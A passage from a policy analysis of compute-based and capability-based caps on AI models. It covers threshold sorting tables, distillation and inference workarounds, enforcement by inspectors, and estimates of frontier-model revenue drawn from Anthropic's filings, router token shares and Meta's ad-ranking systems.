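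Most of the compute figures depend on an assumption about how much data the model was trained on. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, and the table uses the same number for its successor, GLM-5.3. The table uses an assumed 30 trillion tokens for Kimi, MiMo, Qwen and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The figure for gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, is MIRI's estimate.

"Yes" and "no" are based on published figures, including outside estimates. "Likely" and "unlikely" are based on assumptions, and "unclear" means that the answer could easily be yes or no. The two cut-offs on the right are examples, not proposals.

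| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Index score | Score of 40 or more | Within 10 points of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | Undisclosed | Likely | Likely | Likely | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Undisclosed | Likely | Likely | Likely | – | Likely | Likely |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | Undisclosed | Likely | Likely | Likely | Below 65 | Likely | Likely |
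| GPT-6.2 Sol | Closed | Undisclosed | Likely | Likely | Unclear | – | Likely | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Closed | Undisclosed | Likely | Unclear | Unclear | – | Unclear | Unclear |
| Muse Ember | Closed | Undisclosed | Likely | Unclear | Unlikely | – | Unclear | Unclear |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 1.9 × 10²⁵ (assumed data) | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | 46 | Yes | Unlikely |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 9.4 × 10²⁴ or more (estimated) | Yes | Unclear | No | – | Unlikely | Unlikely |
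| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 7.6 × 10²⁴ (assumed data) | Likely | Unclear | Unlikely | 30 | No | Unlikely |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 6.8 × 10²⁴ (assumed data) | Likely | Unclear | Unlikely | 32 | No | Unlikely |
| gpt-oss-120B | Open | 5 × 10²⁴ (estimated) | Yes | No | No | – | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ (assumed data) | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | 20 | No | Unlikely |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 2.9 × 10²⁴ (assumed data) | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | 33 | No | Unlikely |

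If the threshold is 10²⁴ FLOP, every model in the table probably counts as frontier, including Qwen3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so that model would fall below the threshold. A frontier-only cap at 10²⁴ would therefore leave users with little more than very small or rather old models.

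The number of open-weight models above a 10²⁵ threshold depends on assumptions about how they were trained. Kimi K3.1 Pro exceeds it unless its developer used fewer than 16 trillion tokens. V4-Pro, MiMo and GLM-5.3 also exceed it if their developers used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. An estimate that treats every open-weight model as a permitted substitute would therefore understate the cost of a cap at 10²⁵, and would understate the cost of a cap at 10²⁴ by much more.

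A cap with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP probably covers only closed models, but it is unclear which ones. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts the training compute of Claude Opus 4 at an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 at 5 × 10²⁵, with both estimates marked as speculative. If the cheaper models of 2026 still use about a third as much training compute as the flagships, some of them could now be above 10²⁶.

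A rule based on capability may treat related models the same even when a rule based on compute would separate them. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Sol comes within half a point of Astra on one coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. A rule based on that benchmark would almost have to cover both models.

Lowering the score threshold from 40 to 30 would raise the number of open-weight models it covers in Artificial Analysis' list from one to six. Whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as frontier depends on the type of rule. It probably does under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or a score of 40, but not under a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP or a rule that requires a score within ten points of the best model's. If Claude Fable 5.2's top score of 65 comes from an older, easier version of the index, the real gap is smaller and Kimi might also meet the ten-point rule.

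### Distilled and fine-tuned models

Distillation makes a model's own training compute a poor guide to its abilities. Suppose the imaginary provider from earlier made Small by training it on a trillion tokens written by Large. There are at least three ways to count the compute:

| What counts | Calculation | Total for Small (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Small's own training | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| That, plus writing the training text | 10²⁴ + 10¹² tokens × 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
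| That, plus Large's own training | 1.4 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²⁶ | 3.01 × 10²⁶ |

Small is either far below a threshold of 10²⁶ or three times above it, depending on whether the larger model's training counts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to the final model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Aguirre's plan would also count the larger model's training.

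Counting the compute used to train a larger model toward the total for a smaller model made from it catches copies of dangerous models. But users would lose much more, because many companies make their cheap models from their expensive ones, and this rule would remove both at once. The rule also requires information about the larger model's training that the smaller model's developer may not have. A company that collected another firm's outputs through a paid service does not know how much compute went into that firm's model. A capability test avoids this problem because the regulator tests the smaller model itself.

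Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further, often for one purpose. If only the additional training counted, any provider could escape the cap by briefly fine-tuning a frontier model. The fine-tuned model's total therefore has to include the compute used to train the original. Epoch AI does not count fine-tuned versions separately in its own list, and it expected the EU not to regulate them separately unless they significantly changed the risk. That works for a law about developers' duties, since the original developer already has those duties, but a cap on inference has to cover the fine-tuned version wherever it runs.

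Counting the original model's training compute toward models built on it would extend the cap to companies that never trained a large model. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs* reports that the American company Cognition made its coding model SWE-2.1 by reinforcement learning on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. If the original passed 10²⁵ FLOP, a cap at that level would also stop Cognition's product. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek similarly reused its original V3 design in its R1, V3.1 and V3.2 models.

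A cap that lists models by name can also fail to cover the same model under another name. TecAdmin describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but with fewer safeguards and only for approved organisations, so a ban on "Claude Fable 5.2" would not cover it.

### Buying capability with more inference

A provider can also get better answers from a model below the threshold by using more computing for each answer. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning, or try the task many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 10% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and a test shows which ones work. The chance that at least one of 22 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%, but making 22 attempts takes 22 times as much computing as making one.

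Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold can improve performance as much as increasing pre-training compute by a factor of 3 to 10. The gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few orders of magnitude. This matters for regulation because, according to Ansari, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training to achieve in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute at inference.

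What this costs per task depends heavily on the exchange rate. If ten times the inference is worth *v* times the training, making up for a training gap of *G* takes this much more inference:

Extra inference = 10^(log *G* ÷ log *v*)

The imaginary provider's Large model used 15 times as much training compute as Medium and 300 times as much as Small. The table is for a task that Large needs 10,000 tokens to complete. It uses both ends of Ord's range and is calculated as if the gains never level off.

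| Model | Value of 10× inference | Extra inference | Tokens | FLOP | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | – | None | 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | $0.10 |
| Medium | 10× training | 15× | 150,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | $0.15 |
| Medium | 3× training | 290× | 2.9 million | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | $2.90 |
| Small | 10× training | 300× | 3 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ | $0.30 |
| Small | 3× training | 160,000× | 1.6 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | $160 |

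Users of Medium would pay 1.5 times as much for the same result at the favourable rate and 29 times as much at the unfavourable rate. The last row is probably impossible because the gains would level off first. Real prices leave some room for the exchange. Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.18 per million tokens, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output. A user who switched from Claude to DeepSeek could buy at least 44 times as many tokens for the same money.

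Computing capacity could limit users more than price does. Shutting down Large frees enough chips for ordinary use of Medium, but matching Large's quality with Medium takes about four times the computing per task, even at the favourable rate. The freed chips could handle only about 27% of Large's former work at that rate, or 1.4% at the unfavourable rate. A frontier-only cap could therefore leave total inference the same or higher while users got less done.

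Extra inference compute helps much more with some tasks than with others. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks that take many steps and have answers that can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Generating more translations or pieces of advice helps less, since the user still has to choose among them. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also describe a pattern in which accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Under this pattern, if raising accuracy from 60% to 70% takes ten times as much compute, raising it from 70% to 80% takes another tenfold increase.

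To close this route, a government would have to limit inference per task as well as training compute, as Aguirre's combined ceiling does. Testing each model at the highest setting its provider offers would close it only partly, because customers could still run a thousand attempts themselves and pick the best.

### What each cap requires of inspectors

A frontier-only cap requires inspectors to know which model is running on a chip. Because providers often switch models on shared machines, an occasional visit would prove little. Inspectors would need either trustworthy records from the provider or chips that report which parameters they have loaded.

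Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference, using a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". For fifteen of them, the underlying technology is already in commercial use at a major provider. The ratings reflect whether the technology exists, not whether it can withstand cheating. They hold for a cooperative provider and for users of low to medium skill. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove controls built into a model, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed exactly on five and gave more cautious ratings on the other two.

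These weaknesses matter less if the threshold is high, because there are few providers to watch. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, sees this as one of the main advantages of rules based on large training runs, since they put the burden on big companies and spare users. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 through its own service and three large cloud companies. But Artificial Analysis lists 29 providers for GLM-5.3, and anyone else with enough chips can download it and run it privately.

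A cap on all AI inference can be set in chips, chip-hours or electricity, regardless of the model, so inspectors would not have to settle arguments about distillation, fine-tuning or test scores. They would still have to separate AI from other work, since the same graphics chips also run scientific simulations and games. A limit on electricity would also weaken as chips became more efficient, because the same amount of electricity would produce more tokens.

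The harder problem is the number of operators. If each parameter takes half a byte, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 H100 chips. Qwen3.8 27B needs about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming card. A universal cap would have to cover everyone who owns such a card, as well as phones and office computers. MIRI doubts that inspectors could reliably monitor even clusters of 16 H100s. Ansari's ratings cover commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on people's own machines as a gap in coverage.

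A government would probably exempt small operators and meter only large data centres. Some use would then move to exempt machines, so the cap would cost less than a complete one but also restrict less. A frontier-only cap with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would be the hardest to enforce. Inspectors would have to identify the model on each shared machine and also find small operators, because models such as Qwen3.8 27B would be illegal on a home computer while smaller ones remained legal.

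## Estimating how much language-model revenue comes from frontier models

With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, frontier models probably earn about nine-tenths of language-model revenue. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the share could be anywhere from a sixth to nearly all. The range is wide because developers publish only company-wide sales, if any, and the cost of a frontier-only cap depends on the sales of each model. Token counts and list prices can partly make up for the missing data.

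### Anthropic's accounts

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file in the United States before it offers shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

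Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. For 2026, *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives $4.73 billion for the first quarter, $11.56 billion for the second and $16.96 billion for the third. These are measured figures, but the interim accounts for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

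Most of this revenue comes from inference. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, describe subscriptions and the use of Anthropic's models and products as the company's main sources of revenue. Capping all AI inference at zero would therefore remove nearly all language-model revenue.

Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and took in $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That left 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after marketing and the fees it pays to sales partners. Its total computing bill was $8.95 billion, most of which went to training, research and its own use of Claude. A cap would also stop free use of Claude, which earns nothing directly and, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, cost at most $640 million.

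If a ban let Anthropic save all its serving, partner and marketing costs, it would lose 66 cents of profit for each dollar of revenue. A sudden ban would probably cost it more, because it has already ordered the chips. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, at about $895.4 billion. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than the $67.8 billion that four quarters like the third would bring in. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic cannot leave most of its largest contracts unless the supplier fails to deliver.

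Current revenue may also understate demand. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more than its chips could supply. Rijo reports that it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity it orders years ahead. A company with spare chips would not do that, so scarce supply was probably at least part of the reason growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand for Claude is nearing saturation.

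According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement could remove some of that revenue even without a cap.

### Dividing Claude's revenue between models

Sacra uses the filing to break down revenue by type of payment, not by model. Customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue. Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion.

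List prices give some idea of how the usage revenue might divide among models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, and Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Output costs five times as much as input for each model, so for the same number of input and output tokens, Opus always costs twice as much as Sonnet, and Fable four times as much.

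Each model's share of revenue is its share of tokens times its relative price, divided by the sum of those products for all models. If 60% of tokens go through Sonnet, 30% through Opus and 10% through Fable, at relative prices of 1, 2 and 4, the products are 60, 60 and 40. Fable then earns 40 ÷ 160, or 25%, of the revenue. Both token mixes in the table are assumptions.

| Tokens through Sonnet, Opus and Fable | Revenue from Fable | From Fable and Opus | From all three |
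|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 25% | 63% | 100% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 71% | 93% | 100% |

With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, all three current models probably count as frontier models, and so does nearly all of Anthropic's revenue, whatever the mix of models used. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for the older Claude Sonnet 4 was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Fable is likely to count, but Opus and Sonnet might not. The frontier share of usage revenue could then be 25% if only Fable counts, or 100% if all three do.

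Subscriptions also make the estimate harder, because one monthly price covers several models. In the first mix above, Fable earns 25% of usage revenue, which is about 20% of Anthropic's total revenue. If no subscriber would cancel over losing Fable, the share of total revenue at risk stays at 20%. If every subscriber pays only to get Fable, the share rises to 41%. The second assumption is extreme, but some people surely subscribe to get the best model even though they use it for only a few requests.

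### Comparing Anthropic with other developers

OpenAI has also filed for a listing, but confidentially, and its chief executive has said it will not go public this year, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI therefore has no public registration statement to compare with Anthropic's. Sacra reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026 and that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. These user counts are a poor guide to revenue, since most people use chatbots without paying. Google can also build Gemini into Search, Workspace, Android and Chrome, where the model may make another product more valuable without being sold separately.

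Revenue from open-weight models is spread even more widely, because the developer may receive nothing when another company sells access. Sacra gives the example of Fireworks, an American company that serves Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so payments for that model count as Cursor's revenue. Counting only open-weight developers' sales would therefore understate what people pay to use their models.

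Press reports often give a run rate instead of booked revenue. A run rate takes a recent period's sales and scales them up to a year. For a company that is growing quickly, it can be far above anything the company has yet earned. Anthropic put its run rate at about $81 billion for the end of October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. Its booked revenue for the twelve months to September was $35.3 billion:

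$33.24 billion (first nine months of 2026) + $4.59 billion (2025) − $2.55 billion (first nine months of 2025) = $35.3 billion

Suppose a rival had also booked $35.3 billion over those twelve months. The two companies would have equal shares, but an estimate that used Anthropic's run rate and the rival's booked revenue would give Anthropic 70%. A reader could easily make this mistake with Sacra's summary of Anthropic, which lists revenue of $80 billion for 2026. The text below that figure explains that it is an annualised estimate for late October. To book $80 billion in 2026, Anthropic would have to earn nearly $47 billion in the last quarter.

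Sales through cloud companies create another mismatch. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own platforms, bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's fees to sales partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Anthropic records those fees as a cost, so its revenue must include the full amount customers pay.

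A developer that recorded only what it received from the cloud companies would report less revenue for the same sales. Without the partner fees, Anthropic's revenue for the half-year would have been about $13.5 billion, or 17% lower. The effect on the frontier share is modest. If closed models earn 82% of all revenue and their revenue falls by 17%, their share falls to 79%. The full amount is the right measure of total customer spending, as long as the cloud companies' sales of the same tokens are not counted again.

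The same problem arises with customers that build products on Claude. Suppose a coding company charges its users $100 and pays Anthropic $70 for tokens (both numbers are invented). Users have spent $100, but adding the two companies' revenue gives $170. Counting only Anthropic's revenue would leave out the other $30, which the coding company could lose if the model shut down. Five unnamed customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so double-counting a few large resellers could badly distort a total.

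### From tokens to revenue

Token counts cover many developers at once, which partly makes up for the missing accounts. OpenRouter gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection, so it can count the tokens each model processes. A study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter found that open-weight models handled about a third of them by late 2025. In a later snapshot by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, open-weight models handled 69.1% of tokens.

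OpenRouter itself cautions that token volume does not directly correspond to spending, as Sacra notes. To get from one to the other, let *s* be the closed models' share of tokens, and let *r* be the average price of a closed-model token divided by that of an open-weight token. Then:

Closed share of revenue = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + 1 − *s*)

If closed models cost ten times as much per token as open-weight models, they earn most of the revenue. Of every 100 tokens in the snapshot, 69.1 come from open-weight models and 30.9 from closed models. At 1 unit per open-weight token, open-weight models earn 69.1 units and closed models earn 309. Closed models therefore earn about 82% of the 378.1 units of revenue from less than a third of the tokens.

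The estimate depends on both the token share and the price ratio, as the table shows for the snapshot and the earlier study.

| Closed price ÷ open-weight price | Closed revenue share with 30.9% of tokens | With two-thirds of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 | 57% | 86% |
| 5 | 69% | 91% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 96% | 99% |

Current list prices are consistent with almost any of these ratios above 1. If customers send three input tokens for each output token, a million tokens cost $4 with Sonnet 5.5, $8 with Opus 5.5 and $16 with Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.18, though it may assume a different mix of input and output. The three prices are about 22, 44 and 89 times DeepSeek's. At the snapshot's token shares, those ratios would give closed models 91%, 95% or 98% of revenue.

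But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a cheap model, and a larger open-weight model probably costs several times as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro does about six and a half times as much computation per token as Flash, on the assumptions behind the sorting table in the previous section. If its price were proportionally higher, it would cost about $1.20, and the ratios would be only about 3, 7 and 14. This is a rough guess, but it makes ten a reasonable middle value for the market.

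Discounts lower the ratio of closed to open-weight prices. According to Sacra, Anthropic charges less for input that a customer sends repeatedly and for work that can wait. A customer whose coding agent rereads the same files many times would pay well below the list price. If discounts halved the average price of closed models and didn't change open-weight prices, a ratio of ten would become five, and the closed models' share of revenue would fall from 82% to 69%.

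### Cheap models from closed developers

Not every closed model is a frontier model. OpenAI and Google sell cheaper closed models alongside their flagships, and these handle much of OpenRouter's traffic. In the week ending 18 August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens, while Anthropic's more powerful Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Sacra mentions Luna as part of OpenAI's aggressive price cuts for developers.

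The correction starts by dividing the tokens from closed models into price classes. The next table uses the snapshot's shares, the three Claude prices above and an assumed mix of 60% Sonnet, 30% Opus and 10% Fable. Each class covers every developer's models at about that price. Closed models then cost an average of $6.40 per million tokens, and a price of $0.64 for open-weight models keeps the ratio between the two at ten.

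| Class | Tokens (millions) | Price per million | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable class | 3.09 | $16 | $49 | 20% |
| Opus class | 9.27 | $8 | $74 | 31% |
| Sonnet class | 18.54 | $4 | $74 | 31% |
| Open-weight | 69.10 | $0.64 | $44 | 18% |

Closed models still earn 82% of revenue, but the frontier share is 20% if only the Fable class counts as frontier and 51% if the Opus class counts too. Treating all closed models as frontier could therefore overstate the revenue at risk by a factor of four.

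Some closed models may be nearly as cheap as open-weight ones. If half of the closed tokens come from models that also cost $0.64, and the other half keep the mix in the table, the three Claude classes account for 65% of all revenue instead of 82%, and the Fable class alone accounts for 16%. The cheap closed models account for 6%, even though they handle as many tokens as the three Claude classes together.

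Some open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably count as frontier at 10²⁵ FLOP. If such models earned half of the open-weight revenue in the table, the frontier share at that threshold would rise from 82% to 91%.

### What token counts from a router miss

OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Even if all Claude tokens had cost $20 per million, the price of Claude Fable 5.1 with the same three-to-one mix, Anthropic's $26.3 billion of usage revenue would have paid for about 1,300 trillion tokens in nine months. The OpenRouter study covered 100 trillion tokens from all developers. OpenRouter has probably grown since, but its data would give reliable shares only if its traffic very closely resembled the rest of the market.

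Router data almost certainly don't represent all paid use of language models. People who subscribe to Claude or ChatGPT don't use a router, and neither do companies that buy Claude through their Amazon or Microsoft accounts. Large customers are likely to have their own contracts, and those that spent at least $100,000 in a year provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra. Developers who choose a router want to switch easily between models, so they probably care more about price than the average customer. This suggests that router data overstate the open-weight share of paid use.

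Anthropic's accounts can be used to check the version with many cheap closed models, in which closed models earn 71% of revenue and open-weight models earn 29%. Anthropic alone earned $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Even if OpenAI, Google and every other closed developer had sold nothing, open-weight models would have needed about $6.9 billion in sales that quarter to reach 29%. At $0.64 per million tokens, that is nearly 11,000 trillion tokens in three months. If the other closed developers had together sold as much as Anthropic, open-weight models would have needed $13.8 billion in sales.

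Sales that large seem unlikely, although nobody has published accounts that would settle it. The open-weight share of revenue is probably well below what the snapshot implies, so the late-2025 figure of a third of tokens may be closer to the truth for paid use as a whole. Router data also excludes people who run open-weight models on their own machines, which brings no revenue to any model seller but could still be stopped by a cap.

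### A range for each threshold

These figures give a low case and a high case. The low case uses the snapshot, with closed models handling 30.9% of tokens and half of those coming from cheap models. The high case assumes that closed models handle two-thirds of tokens and that customers use the best ones heavily, with 50% of closed-model tokens in the Fable class, 30% in the Opus class and 20% in the Sonnet class. Open-weight tokens cost $0.64 per million in both cases.

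| Models that count as frontier | Revenue share, low case | Revenue share, high case |
|---|---|---|
| Fable class | 16% | 69% |
| Fable and Opus classes | 40% | 90% |
| Fable, Opus and Sonnet classes | 65% | 97% |
| All closed models | 71% | 97% |
| All closed models and half of open-weight revenue | 86% | 99% |

Some models' status is unclear, so each threshold rule could cover fewer or more of these classes. The next table gives the lowest and highest share for each rule. Anthropic's accounts suggest that the low case is too low, so the working value is two-thirds of the way from the lowest share to the highest, rounded to the nearest 5%. For the 10²⁶ and ten-point rules, the working value includes only the Fable and Opus classes. The shares are estimates based on assumed token mixes, and the working values are judgements.

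| Threshold rule | Fewest models covered | Most models covered | Range | Working value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All closed models and half of open-weight revenue | Nearly everything | 86% to nearly 100% | 95% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Fable, Opus and Sonnet classes | Nearly everything | 65% to nearly 100% | 90% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Fable class | Fable, Opus and Sonnet classes | 16% to 97% | 75% |
| Index score of 40 or more | Fable, Opus and Sonnet classes | All closed models and half of open-weight revenue | 65% to 99% | 90% |
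| Within 10 points of the best | Fable class | Fable, Opus and Sonnet classes | 16% to 97% | 75% |

For the 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ rules, the width of the range depends mostly on how much revenue open-weight models earn. Which of them pass the threshold can change the frontier share by more than 20 percentage points if open-weight models earn 29% of the total, but has little effect if they earn only 3%, as in the high case.

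For the 10²⁶ rule, the unknown training compute of mid-priced closed models matters about as much as the unknown token mix. In the low case, counting the Opus and Sonnet classes as frontier along with the Fable class raises the frontier share from 16% to 65%, while counting only the Fable class but moving to the high case raises it to 69%. A regulator could remove most of this uncertainty by ordering a few large companies to report each model's training compute and sales.

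The ten-point rule gives the same range, but the uncertainty is about the test scores of mid-priced closed models instead of their training compute.

These shares can also change within months. The open-weight share of tokens in the snapshot is about twice the share in the late-2025 study. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, though its total revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. If prices fall faster for frontier models than for other models, the frontier share of revenue can shrink even as people use frontier models more.

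## AI serving outside paid language-model services

A universal cap would cover much inference that is not sold by the token. AI models choose the posts and ads on social media, rank search results, translate videos, check card payments for fraud and steer driverless cars. A frontier-only cap would miss most of these models because they are too small or too specialised, and few of them are sold separately. Advertising is the largest of the uses visible in company accounts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned $63.06 billion from ads in the third quarter of 2026, out of $64.60 billion in total revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). That is 3.7 times Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter.

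### How Meta chooses an ad

When someone opens Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to pick an ad from tens of millions of candidates. A retrieval system called Andromeda first narrows these to several thousand, as AdExchanger's *Meta Crushed Q2 Ad Revenue* describes. A ranking model then predicts how likely the person is to click on each remaining ad or buy the product.

Meta uses these predictions to work out which ad would earn it the most. Suppose one advertiser offers $20 per sale and the model predicts one sale per thousand views, while another offers $5 and the model predicts six. The first ad is worth 2 cents a view to Meta and the second is worth 3 cents, so Meta shows the second. Without the predictions, it would probably choose the higher bid and earn a third less.

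Meta does much of the computing to choose ads before anyone opens the app. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a large model that processes thousands of a person's past clicks, views and purchases in the background and stores a compact summary. A faster model then combines the summary with fresh information and the candidate ads. If a cap stopped only the background model, Meta could keep using the stored summaries for a while, though they would slowly go out of date.

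The faster model is also large. Meta (2026) reports that the one it launched on Instagram in late 2025 can have about a trillion parameters, spread over several chips, and responds in roughly 100 milliseconds. Meta compares its complexity to the roughly 10 billion FLOP per token of a leading language model. To reduce computation, the model processes the person's history once per request instead of once per ad.

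Meta does not say how many chips this takes, so the figures here are a rough estimate. About 3.64 billion people use its apps each day, according to Meta (2026). If each of them triggers 50 ad requests a day, and each request takes as much computation as 1,000 evaluations of 10 billion FLOP each, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. At the 35% utilisation Meta reports for the model, about 60,000 H100s could handle this if requests arrived evenly around the clock. With 100 evaluations per request, 6,000 would be enough. The estimate leaves out ad retrieval, the background models and the ranking of ordinary posts.

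On the higher estimate, Meta earns about $380 in ad revenue for every 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the imaginary provider's Large earns $25. Even if only a quarter of Meta's ad revenue depends on the model, that is still $95 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP. If a partial cap covered all of Meta's computing, the company would therefore cut many other uses before it stopped ranking ads.

Counting Nvidia chips would be a poor way to measure this work. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that Andromeda can now run on chips from Nvidia and AMD and on Meta's own MTIA chips. Capital spending is a poor measure too, because Meta's $34.91 billion for the third quarter of 2026 also paid for data centres and for machines that train language models.

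### An advertising model could count as frontier

Meta uses GEM, a larger model than the ones that choose ads, to improve the rest of its advertising models by transferring what GEM has learned to them (Meta, 2025). Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) reports that GEM trains on several thousand of the newest chips at 20% to 25% of their maximum speed, and that the computing used to train it grew fourfold in 12 months.

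Meta does not publish GEM's total compute. If Meta used 5,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and ran them at 22.5% of that speed, GEM would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days, 10²⁵ in just over seven weeks and 10²⁶ in about 17 months. The number of chips and their speed are assumptions, but GEM could plausibly be above 10²⁵ already.

The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so it would probably not cover GEM. A cap on "any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP" might cover it. If the cap also counted a larger model's training compute towards the smaller models that learn from it, as Aguirre's does, it could also cover the models that choose an ad on each page view. To exempt advertising, a government would have to limit the cap to general-purpose models.

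Meta is also adding language models directly to the system. According to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), a language model now analyses every public post in Instagram's Feed and Reels, its short-video section. Meta also put its first generative model into ad retrieval that quarter. In early pilots, using language models to infer people's preferences raised conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) in app ads on Instagram by 1%. A frontier-only cap might force Meta to use weaker language models for these jobs, but the pilots suggest that it would lose little revenue for now.

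### Revenue that depends on AI and revenue that AI adds

AI models help choose nearly all of Meta's ads, so they contribute to nearly all of the $63 billion, but Meta would not lose all of that revenue without them. Newspapers sold ads for centuries without predicting what each reader would buy, and Meta could still choose ads by simple rules based on age, location or the subject of a post. The revenue that AI adds is the difference between what Meta earns now and what it would earn with the best method still allowed.

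TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reports that Meta says its AI investments bring in "substantial incremental advertising revenue", but gives no amount. The best clues are the gains Meta reports when it upgrades a model. The table draws on the two earnings calls, BestMediaInfo's *Inside GEM, Meta’s ads foundation model that boosts conversions* for the second quarter of 2025, PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* for the third, and PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* for the first quarter of 2026.

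| Quarter | Upgrade | Gain reported by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | GEM or Andromeda | About 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% on Facebook |
| Q3 2025 | Trial of a new run-time ranking model | More than 2% more conversions on Instagram |
| Q4 2025 | GEM and the new way of processing user histories | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook; over 1% more conversions on Instagram |
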